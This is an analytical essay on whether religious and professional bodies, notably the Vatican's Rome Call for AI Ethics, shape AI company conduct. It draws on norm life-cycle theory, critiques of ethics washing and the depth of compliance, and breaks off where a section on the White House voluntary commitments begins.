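# Religious and other non-state moral institutions as conveners of AI norms

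## The Rome Call, interfaith statements and professional codes

Churches, professional societies and campaign groups cannot legislate for or inspect the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), but they can act as conveners. A convener brings others together and asks them to sign up to a norm that it cannot enforce. A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave. The signatories may be companies, governments or other conveners, and they usually make a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

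Conveners have succeeded in other fields. A coalition of non-governmental groups campaigned for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bars member states from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel landmines. In AI, conveners have so far produced statements. The most prominent is the Rome Call, which the Vatican issued in 2020 and whose signatories now include Microsoft, IBM and leaders from most of the major religions. Protestant, Jewish and Muslim bodies have also issued declarations, and the computing professions have codes of conduct that are older than any of these. Whether these documents have changed how companies or states behave depends first on what they commit anyone to do.

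### The text of the Rome Call

Five people signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed for the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, which had proposed the text. The others were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation.

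The Academy belongs to the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which signs treaties and sends diplomats as states do. The Call, however, is neither a treaty nor Church teaching. Three days before the signing, Paglia told reporters that it was a document of shared commitments and "not an official text of the Academy", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). He also said that "those directly concerned" had invited the Academy to take up such subjects.

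The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers three areas: ethics, education and rights. Under ethics, AI must discriminate against no one, serve the good of every human being and care for the planet, and nobody may use it to exploit people. Under education, the signatories want curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, and access to lifelong learning for the elderly, including offline services. The section on rights is about regulation. It proposes a "duty of explanation", so that people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision about them, and expresses particular concern about facial recognition.

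That last part also introduces "algor-ethics", soon written algorethics: building ethical principles into algorithms from the start. The idea is closely associated with Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and member of the Academy. Benanti's reasoning, at the same press conference, was that machines choose on the basis of numbers, so somebody has to find a way to make judgements of good and bad computable. The Call does not attempt this translation. It offers six principles instead:

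- **Transparency:** AI systems must, "in principle", be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** everyone's needs count, so that everyone can benefit.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** no creating bias and no acting on it.
- **Reliability:** systems must be able to work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

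The Rome Call uses "must" throughout but seldom makes clear who has to do what, or by when. The wording is much weaker where the signatories describe their own future conduct. The sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics, and the duty of explanation is something it will be "essential to consider". New forms of regulation "must be encouraged", which leaves a company free to oppose any particular bill on facial recognition without contradicting what it signed. The text sets no deadlines or reporting duties, and it provides for no audits, no penalties, and no procedure for hearing complaints or removing signatories.

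The Rome Call's most definite requirement is that each person must be aware when he or she is interacting with a machine. An outsider could check whether a company meets it by opening the company's chatbot.

The conveners have since described the Call in stronger terms than its text supports. *The call*, a web page by the RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican foundation that promotes the document, states that the signatories "committed to request" AI that does not have greater profit, or the gradual replacement of people in the workplace, as its sole goal. The 2020 text does not contain the word "profit" or any sentence about keeping people in their jobs. The closest passage is a hope in the introduction that technology will support human beings and nature rather than gradually replace them. The page also makes the principles stricter. It replaces "in principle explainable" with "understandable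 to all", a standard that no large neural network meets, and it replaces responsibility with accountability, with the rule that somebody must always answer for what a machine does. It ends by stating that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The foundation's press release on a later signing, *AI Ethics* (2023), states that the Call "binds its signatories to comply".

Even the stronger version is loose. A company that builds a product for profit and one other purpose has not made profit its sole goal, and a promise to "request" a kind of AI is odd from a company that makes AI. Still, the difference between the versions matters to anyone who wants to hold a signatory to its word. Microsoft and IBM signed the 2020 text, so that is the fair standard for them. Later companies had more warning, because a booklet edition of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for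 AI Ethics* (2020), in circulation by 2024, opens with the summary about profit and jobs, before the text.

The people behind the Call also disagreed about what a signature meant. Benanti said that IBM and Microsoft were signing so that ethical principles would be present in the products they "develop, sell and implement", which is a claim about engineering. Paglia spoke of signatories "confirming their own practices", which implies no change in what they do, and being willing to pay the costs that might follow. Smith made a weaker claim at the signing, that the Call was an important step in promoting a "conversation" (RenAIssance Foundation, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, 2022).

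Six years later, in October 2026, Pope Leo XIV addressed a meeting organised by the same Academy. He had published an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that May. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he argued that many of the right principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions able to put them into practice, which he called perhaps the most urgent challenge of all. These institutions would have shared standards, independent oversight and clear lines of accountability, all of which the Rome Call lacks.

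### Who signed later

The Academy wanted the first signing to start a movement, and in April 2021 Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation to run it. Universities joined early, and the Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* describes an October 2022 summit at the University of Notre Dame in the United States where eight of them signed.

On 10 January 2023 Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call at the Vatican. The Foundation organised the event with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a body of Islamic scholars under the patronage of the Emirati foreign minister, and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations. Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz represented the Rabbinate's council, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah represented the Forum. Francis received them and said that nobody should entrust decisions about a human being's life and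 fate to an algorithm, particularly decisions about asylum seekers. Microsoft, IBM and the FAO sent representatives to repeat their support.

In April 2024 the network equipment maker Cisco became the third large technology company to sign the Rome Call. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England on 30 April, as Light of Truth reported.

The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, a year later than Paglia had first announced. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) gives the organisers' figures: eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. The RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) shows that the sixteen were individual religious leaders, so some faiths had more than one signatory. The thirteen nations attended but did not sign. The faiths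 present included Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í Faith, and *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) by Religions for Peace Japan, the local co-organiser, also lists Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism.

The organisers called the Rome Call "representative of most people on the planet", since 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition and leaders from all the major ones had signed. This seems a poor inference, because nobody has the authority to sign for Hinduism or Buddhism as a whole, and most believers have presumably never heard of the document.

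The meeting did show a skill that conveners have and companies lack. Andrea Ciucci, a Vatican priest who helped coordinate it, told Religion News Service that it was hard to bring Muslim and Jewish representatives to the same table nine months into the war in Gaza. He avoided doctrine and kept to practical good works, since he thought nobody would "get out of" a theological debate between religions alive.

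Two further texts came out of Hiroshima, both from Religions for Peace Japan. The *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the six principles to generative AI and is more concrete than the parent document. It says that users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, and that there should be standards to certify where digital content came from and a reliable method for tracing its history. It does not assign anyone to write those standards. The *Hiroshima Appeal* is about war. Its signers express grave concern over autonomous weapons, which attack without further human judgement, and over the danger that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. They urge the countries concerned and the United Nations to act quickly, but name no treaty or date.

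The chip designer Qualcomm signed the Rome Call on 13 June 2025, and the business software company Salesforce signed on 27 October. At the Salesforce ceremony, Renzo Pegoraro, the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, said the Call was about "translating ethics into practice", according to the Academy's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

In January 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation added two civil-society signatories, the Roya Institute for Global Justice and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Shia Muslim organisation. On 16 November the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum signed a memorandum on AI cooperation. By early December the foundation had announced no new technology company signatory after Salesforce. It has not publicised signings by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which make the strongest public models.

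### Other religious statements

Some of those companies have also signed a declaration on children's dignity in the age of AI, which a meeting in Vatican City adopted on 13 November 2025. Telefono Azzurro, an Italian children's helpline, lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories in *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The more recent Faith-AI Covenant also brings religious leaders and AI companies together.

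Most religious statements on AI have no company signatories. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles with other evangelical leaders. It pairs affirmations with denials on subjects such as medicine, work and war. On war, the signers deny that anyone can hand moral responsibility over to a machine. The Convention itself passed a resolution on AI in 2023. Both Baptist texts were written mainly for believers. In the same month as the resolution, the central committee of the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of more than 350 Protestant, Orthodox and Anglican churches, called on governments to regulate AI.

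The Islamic text with the widest official backing, the Riyadh Charter on AI, comes from governments. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, whose members are states, launched it with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority in 2024. The charter sets out ethical principles for AI in terms of Islamic values. Because states back it, it is a weak example of what a religious body can achieve without them.

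Interfaith texts continue to appear, often in Rome, and their names are easy to confuse. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reported that Christian and Jewish leaders signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence in Rome on 23 October 2025, at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 is a separate text, signed by Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former politicians after an assembly on AI and nuclear war. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) describes it as a call for stronger international cooperation.

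### The codes of the computing professions

A professional code, the rules of conduct that a society of practitioners sets for its members, differs from all of these because it covers individuals. Companies sign the Rome Call, whereas engineers and computer scientists accept a code when they join the society, and it still applies when they change employers.

Two professional codes matter most for AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, last revised its code in 2018. It has 25 principles, beginning with contributing to society and avoiding harm. Members must thoroughly evaluate the systems they build, including their risks. The guidance calls for extraordinary care with machine learning, because a system that learns can change its behaviour after release. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a shorter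 code of ten commitments, revised in 2020. Members undertake to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, to disclose dangers promptly, and to help society understand what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do.

Both societies can discipline members who break the rules, up to expulsion, which is more than the Rome Call provides. But expulsion doesn't stop a programmer from working the way losing a licence stops a doctor, and many people who train AI models belong to neither society. So a code probably has to work by persuasion, if it works at all. Researchers have run experiments to test whether reading one changes what programmers decide.

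### What would count as an effect

Companies that signed the Rome Call have done many admirable things since 2020, but the timing alone does not show that the Call caused any of them. Crediting the Call requires evidence of a change in conduct that would not have happened without the commitment.

A pledge has to be specific enough that an outsider could detect a breach. Each state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty has four years to destroy its stockpiled mines, and inspectors or journalists can count what is left. Most of the Rome Call, including its principle of inclusion, cannot be tested in this way. Its demand that people know when they are dealing with a machine is the best candidate for a test.

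Conduct must also come after the pledge to count as evidence that the Call had an effect. IBM has pointed out that the six principles are "also proposed in" its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, published in 2018. A company that promises what it has already adopted may be sincere, and may find it harder to backslide later, but its existing policy doesn't show that the promise changed anything.

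The hardest part is showing that a signatory would not have acted the same way without signing. If a signatory put clear notices on its chatbots in 2025 saying they were AI, the European Union's AI Act would be enough to explain it, because the Act, adopted in 2024, obliges companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The evidence would be stronger if a signatory had added the notices years earlier, in countries with no such law, while similar companies that had not signed did not.

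Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives limited evidence of a pledge's effect. If eight in ten signatories label their chatbots and seven in ten comparable companies do too, the pledge can account for about one of the eight. It may not account for even that one, because companies choose whether to sign, and those already inclined to behave well find it easiest to sign. Stronger evidence would be a decision that cost the company money, together with records or testimony from the people who made it. Paglia had a point in talking about costs, because a company needs no pledge to do what is already profitable.

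This test is strict, and it suits promises better than ideas. Someone who has signed nothing may still pick up a phrase such as "duty of explanation" and write it into a law or company policy ten years later. Finding that kind of influence would require tracing where such phrases were later used.

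## The view that shared moral language changes conduct over time

Supporters of the Rome Call mostly do not defend it as a contract. In an interview with Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), Benanti described it as "like a cultural movement" and said that its real success will come "when you no longer need it". On this view, the lack of deadlines and audits is no great flaw, because the Call is meant to get companies, governments and religions talking about AI in the same terms, and conduct changes later, as those terms come to seem obvious.

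Benanti works on culture because the same AI technology can be put to very different uses. A coffee roaster can use it to find mouldy beans, and a hospital can use it to choose which emergency patients to treat. A technical standard like those engineers write for electrical plugs would not separate these two cases, so somebody has to look at the use and recognise that choosing patients is a moral decision. Benanti also compares AI to an underground railway, where the location of a station determines who can get to it.

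Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later served as Britain's minister for internet safety, argues that regulation cannot keep up with AI and that religions have long experience of giving moral guidance. The claim about regulation has some support. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But the Rome Call's addendum on generative AI did not come out until July 2024, weeks after the EU had adopted an Act that already covered the subject. If principles have an advantage over law, it is probably that they can guide decisions no legislator thought to regulate.

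### The life cycle of norms

The best-known account of how shared language could change conduct is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. They argue that successful norms go through emergence, then a "cascade" of adoptions, then internalisation. Their main evidence comes from women's suffrage and the laws of war. Benanti did not mention this account to Tews, but his idea of a Call that nobody needs any more is close to its final stage.

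A norm emerges through the efforts of people with strong ideas about how others should behave, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs usually rename or redescribe a problem so that something everybody took for granted begins to look wrong. They also need an organisation to work from, and they have to persuade powerful states because they can rarely force them to do anything. At this stage, one should see a small number of adopters, each won over by hard local campaigning. For example, before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home.

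Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. For example, twenty states had women's suffrage by 1930, and about 60 supported a landmine ban by May 1997. It also matters which states adopt the norm. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 counted for more than the support of a country that had never made or used them. South Africa mattered because of its moral standing under Nelson Mandela.

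**The cascade.** After the tipping point, states adopt the norm because other states have. Governments that already follow it, helped by campaigners, praise those that join and embarrass those that don't. Finnemore and Sikkink think this works because leaders want to belong, to be well thought of, and to have their governments look legitimate. The first twenty states to adopt women's suffrage took more than eighty years, counting from the Seneca Falls women's rights convention of 1848. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. In December 1997, 124 states signed the landmine treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these states ratified it, but ratification, the step that binds a state, came later.

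In a norm cascade, adoption should speed up and local campaigning should matter less. States that hold out should start giving reasons for doing so. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty but argued that it needed to keep using mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink took this as evidence that a norm existed, since otherwise the United States would have had nothing to justify.

In the final stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm. Few now argue about whether women should vote or whether medics deserve protection in war. Much internalisation happens through professions, because training teaches people what to value as well as what to do, and officials carry those values into government. Evidence is hard to find at this stage because people comply without thinking about it or giving reasons.

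Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed, for example, even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Nobody had a good theory of why norms tip or a way to predict which ones would. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate the existence of a norm from its effect on behaviour, so that researchers can test one against the other. A government's excuses for keeping landmines can be evidence of a norm against them even if the government doesn't give them up.

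### Where the Rome Call stands

Almost seven years after the first signing, the Rome Call looks like a norm in the emergence stage. It has recognisable norm entrepreneurs in Benanti and Paglia, an organisation behind it, and a newly coined word, algorethics. Signatories have joined because somebody asked them to. Three large technology companies have followed Microsoft and IBM, roughly one every two years. There is little sign that companies are joining without an invitation or that those outside feel some need to say why they haven't joined, as would happen in a cascade.

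The theory fits awkwardly here because it is about states. A third of the world's states is easy to calculate, but nobody has a list of everyone who ought to sign the Rome Call, so there is no equivalent threshold. The idea of critical adopters carries over better. Most of the signatures since 2020 have come from religious leaders and universities, which do not build AI systems. They resemble the states that joined the landmine ban without ever having made a mine. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, still missing from the announced signatories, are more like France and Britain, which did make mines.

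A defender could answer that the document matters less than its norms, which may be spreading without it. The best example is the rule that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, which is now law in the EU. Benanti's standard of success allows for this, because a norm that everybody follows needs no signatories. But the rule is older than the Call. A California law in force since July 2019 bars people from using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The Vatican and its partners took up an idea that was already spreading, and they may have introduced it to people who would not otherwise have encountered it.

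Even so, a signature could change conduct inside a company. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that people who hold a minority view at home use international norms to strengthen their position. An engineer who thinks a product is unfair could point out that the company's president went to Rome and promised impartiality. Outside critics can do the same in public, and Finnemore and Sikkink think leaders find it uncomfortable when someone compares their words with their actions. Neither method works well when the words are vague, because a manager can agree that the company must be impartial and still ship the product.

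Some of the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review finds that clear, specific norms do better than complicated ones. Sikkink and Margaret Keck add that norms spread especially well across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the path from cause to harm is short. The Call's principles do poorly on both counts. For example, a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. According to the same literature, however, norms based on claims about what is good for all people tend to spread further than local ones, and the Call makes such claims.

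If women's suffrage took eighty years to reach a tipping point, seven years without a cascade does not show that the Rome Call has failed. Such a long timescale protects the view from refutation but makes it hard to combine with Shields's argument. Someone who thinks a law drafted over three years arrives too late for AI should not be content with a norm that takes decades. Norms can move faster than that. The landmine ban went from the launch of an international campaign to a treaty in about five years, though that campaign sought a treaty rather than only a shared moral language.

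### Why religious bodies might convene well

Reach is one advantage that religious bodies have over companies and ordinary pressure groups. Even if most believers have never heard of the Rome Call, a message from a pope or a grand mufti gets to places where nobody reads AI policy papers.

Another advantage of religious conveners is permanence. By Benanti's account, conversations between the Vatican and technology companies began in 2016 or 2017, years before most governments took an interest. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a news report on the website of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops about Pope Leo's launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, traces the Holy See's contacts with the industry to the Minerva Dialogues, which have brought church leaders together with executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn. If norms really do take decades to change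 conduct, it matters that a convener that will still be there in thirty years can wait out a change of chief executive or a lost election.

A religious body also has no AI product to sell, whereas Microsoft's competitors will wonder what it stands to gain when it proposes principles for AI. Leo told the audience at the launch that the Church does not "possess technical answers" or seek to replace experts. Benanti said that the Academy chose the name "Rome Call" over "Vatican Call" because the text was meant to be non-denominational and minimally acceptable to everyone. It even held the first signing on Italian soil, on the Via della Conciliazione in front of the Vatican. Benanti recalled an audience in 2019 at which a technology leader took out a marked-up copy of one of Francis's speeches and told him "we are scared too". Executives may find it easier to admit fear to a pope than to a regulator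 who can fine them.

An institution with no AI product to sell can still have an interest in AI norms. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that standing organisations have agendas, which shape the norms they promote. The Catholic Church teaches that human beings have a unique place in creation, and Pope Leo's firm opposition to legal rights for AI systems follows easily from that. Someone who thinks the moral status of machines is an open question would not regard the Church as a neutral chair for that discussion.

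The more serious objection is that religions disagree with one another about medicine, sexuality, when war is just, and what a person is, and that they speak for only some people. Much of the world's advanced AI comes from northern California and from China, where most people report no religion in surveys, and the engineers who build it are probably not listening closely to religious leaders.

The usual solution is to leave out whatever people would argue about, which is how the Hiroshima meeting reached agreement. In the late 1940s the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell of a group of thinkers who agreed on a list of human rights on condition that nobody asked them why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, was not binding, but eighteen years later the United Nations turned most of it into two treaties. This may be the most encouraging precedent for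 the Rome Call, because a limited agreement among people who disagreed about the reasons for it eventually led to law.

Agreement between rivals can also carry more weight than agreement between friends. Texts agreed on by all three Abrahamic religions are rare, and people notice them. The Rome Call was not the first, although Benanti described it that way, since Jewish, Christian and Muslim representatives had signed a joint paper on end-of-life care at the Vatican in October 2019. But signatories give up content to reach such agreement. Cardinal Michael Czerny, the head of the Vatican's department for human development, said at the encyclical's launch that Christianity's most original contribution was the conviction that a person is always more than their achievements, their data profile or any simulation. That is a substantial claim, and Czerny bases it on a calling from God. Signatories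 of the Rome Call don't have to accept anything so definite, so almost anybody can sign it.

### What Leo asks for in *Magnifica Humanitas*

A pope can issue an encyclical without the agreement of other religions or companies such as Microsoft. Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* is dated 15 May 2026, and he presented it ten days later. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke at the launch, which raised questions about whether the Vatican was influencing the company or the reverse. The Vatican had already published a long note on AI in January 2025. That note, *Antiqua et Nova*, warned against autonomous weapons and called for regulatory decisions to be spread across several levels of society. A commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, finds that the encyclical differs from the note mainly in authority, since Vatican departments wrote the note, whereas the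 encyclical has the full weight of papal social teaching.

In the first paragraph, Leo presents humanity with a choice of what to build and uses the Tower of Babel as a warning. Paragraphs 97 and 104 deal with human responsibility for AI, and he later cited them for the duty to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". The word "reject" goes beyond the Rome Call, which is largely about how to build AI well and, apart from a general rule against exploiting people, names no application that a signatory should refuse to build.

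The encyclical's demands on developers and on states differ. The Associated Press (2026), in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, summarises it as a call for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit. This goes further than the RenAIssance Foundation's gloss on the Rome Call, which says only that profit must not be the sole goal. Chapter three, where Leo discusses responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI, is the relevant part for companies. Chapter four is about truth, work and freedom, and includes a section on unemployment. Chapter five is more about states, and covers AI in weapons, the crisis of multilateralism and the need for diplomacy.

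The encyclical fits the theory of norms best in what it says about schools. Leo calls for an educational alliance for the digital age and gives schools a central role. Finnemore and Sikkink give professional training a large part in making norms habitual. The Catholic Church runs well over 100,000 schools, as well as universities that train engineers and lawyers, and no AI company or campaign group has a comparable network. If the encyclical changes how people build AI, it may do so through students who read it at nineteen and start work a few years later, though this influence would be very difficult to detect.

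### The meeting of 30 October 2026

Leo returned to the subject that autumn, when he received participants in a Vatican meeting called "The Future of AI". The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, among those present. The Academy had worked with Microsoft and IBM on the Rome Call, whereas the Institute wants governments to restrain companies like them.

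Leo's call for institutions to put known principles into practice was the last of five points. The others were that the future of AI is not predetermined, that machines are tools and not persons, that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that AI must serve the common good. Some of what he said was more exact than anything in the Rome Call. *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the Austrian agency Kathpress, reports him saying that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily capable one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The Call also has a principle of reliability, but it doesn't indicate what a company should give up for it. On delegation, he said that people whose names end up on a target list or in a border control database risk becoming mere data points, and that such decisions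 must stay under informed human oversight.

Some of the scientists were delighted. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Leo by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders. Tegmark praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*, 2026). Their praise is good evidence that a pope can attract serious people to a meeting, but weak evidence that he can persuade them, because both men had been calling for tighter control of AI for years.

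Leo's call for institutions bears directly on the theory of the Rome Call. He wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and to have remedies when AI does harm. He said he was uneasy that there had been hardly any progress on this.

Whether this breaks with the Rome Call depends on which version of its theory one means. It is consistent with the 2020 text, which has a section on regulation, and with Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms. They say that an emerging norm usually has to enter international rules and organisations before it can reach a tipping point, because rules define what counts as a violation and let states coordinate their disapproval. Benanti told Tews that putting the principles into practice was very different from agreeing on them. On this reading, the Call was the first step and Leo was asking for the next one.

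The spread of women's suffrage and of the laws of war is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared language changes conduct by itself. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of suffrage may seem to support that idea, because suffrage spread without international institutions behind it, but each country that adopted it did so by changing its own law on who could vote. The laws of war spread through treaties. In neither case did governments endorse a set of principles and then gradually come to comply, which is roughly what companies would have to do if a purely cultural reading of the Rome Call were right.

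Leo may also have overestimated how much people already know. Nearly everyone accepts that AI should be impartial, but that principle can be met in conflicting ways. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend, and two groups reoffend at different rates. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that, outside special cases, a risk score cannot both mean the same thing for members of each group and make errors at the same rate for each. Somebody has to choose between these two kinds of fairness, and a commitment to impartiality doesn't settle which. An institution of the kind Leo wants would spend much of its time deciding what the principles mean, and the signatories of the Rome Call might well find that they had never agreed on the meaning.

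His most specific request concerned weapons, where the principle is easier to turn into a rule. He asked governments to use the annual conference on the UN convention restricting certain conventional arms, in Geneva in mid-November, to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

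## The view that a pledge without checks changes little

Leo's complaint about missing institutions was an old one. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published three days after Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call, said the six principles were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's, and called for independent outside oversight of such programmes. Microsoft had claimed that advice from its AI ethics committee had cost it significant sales, but it did not identify the technologies involved, so outsiders could not check whether it had turned down business on principle.

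### Ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation uses ethical statements to look responsible or put off regulation without changing its conduct. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethics was becoming the new industry self-regulation. It appeals to companies because, while a law settles which values they have to respect, an ethics programme lets them pick from many frameworks and change their minds later. Wagner called this "ethics shopping".

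Wagner also suggested how to tell a serious programme from a cosmetic one. In a serious programme, outsiders take part early and regularly, and somebody independent oversees the work. The company explains its decisions and why it chose its values over others. It doesn't treat ethics as a replacement for human rights, and it makes clear what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. The Rome Call does fairly well on some of this, since outsiders proposed the text and it quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it provides for no oversight.

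Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepted much of this criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) but thought some critics had gone too far. Companies use ethics as a cover. Google, for example, set up an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and scrapped it about a week later, after staff protested about one of the members. But critics who conclude that moral argument is just public relations are doing what Bietti calls "ethics bashing", and they lose the means of explaining what is wrong with the companies' conduct. A sceptic would therefore do better to criticise pledges that nobody checks, whatever their moral content.

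It is hard to argue that companies used the Rome Call to delay regulation in Europe, where the Commission proposed its AI Act fourteen months after the signing. The argument is more plausible in the United States, which still has no comprehensive federal AI law, though Congress has many other reasons for not passing one. The charge of ethics washing is also partly about motives, and few outsiders know why a company signed.

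### What high compliance can hide

Another sceptical argument does not depend on motives. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties, even though breaches are rarely punished. Those scholars concluded that breaches usually come from unclear wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and that help and openness work better than sanctions. The paper accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion, arguing that states choose which treaties to make and that most treaties require only a modest departure from what the parties would have done anyway.

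Counting broken promises can mislead unless one also knows how difficult the promises were. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who has supported cuts to music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of an agreement its "depth", meaning how far it takes the parties from what they would have done without it.

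How much a pledge requires can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten AI companies, without a pledge, would give outside testers 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 weeks with each new model before releasing it. If a convener asks them all to promise at least one week, nine already do this and the tenth adds a week. If the convener asks for at least five weeks, three already do this. Suppose the four companies that are one or two weeks short make up the difference, adding six weeks in total, and the other three sign but carry on as before.

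| | Promise of one week | Promise of five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that already did it | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Companies that keep the promise | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Extra weeks of testing, all companies | 1 | 6 |

The easy promise has a perfect record and achieves almost nothing. The harder one has three violators and achieves six times as much.

If the three violators had refused to sign the harder promise, all seven signatories would have kept it, so its record would be perfect too. The signatories would also have averaged just over five weeks of testing, compared with one week for the companies that stayed out. But the pledge added only six weeks in total across the seven companies, so crediting it with the whole gap of about four weeks per company would overstate its effect almost five times.

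Downs and colleagues offer a reason why a convener might settle for an easy promise. In their model, two countries agree to cut their tariffs. The deeper the cut, the more each country gains by cheating, so a deep agreement holds only if each can threaten the other with long retaliation. In their example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to hold a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot hold a cut of much more than 37 percent. The Vatican can't retaliate against Microsoft at all, so by this reasoning it can hold Microsoft only to promises the company would gain very little by breaking, unless customers, investors or the press punish the company for breaking them.

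The Rome Call fits this account well. IBM and Microsoft both had their own principles before signing. Microsoft committed itself in 2018 to fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Rome Call has the same six principles, except that it calls fairness "impartiality" and accountability "responsibility."

One reply is that a promise to maintain current practice can be deep when standards are falling. If competition would push a company to cut its testing from five weeks to two, a promise to keep it at five is valuable, even though it requires no change on the day of signing. Downs and colleagues' definition of depth allows for this because it compares conduct with what would have happened without the promise, not with past conduct. AI companies are under this kind of pressure. But the promise helps only if somebody notices when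 the company starts to cut testing.

### How 16 companies scored on their promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on product safety, system security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. These pledges should have had better prospects than any the Vatican could arrange, because the government that convened the companies could follow up with regulation, and the companies promised to keep the commitments until it did.

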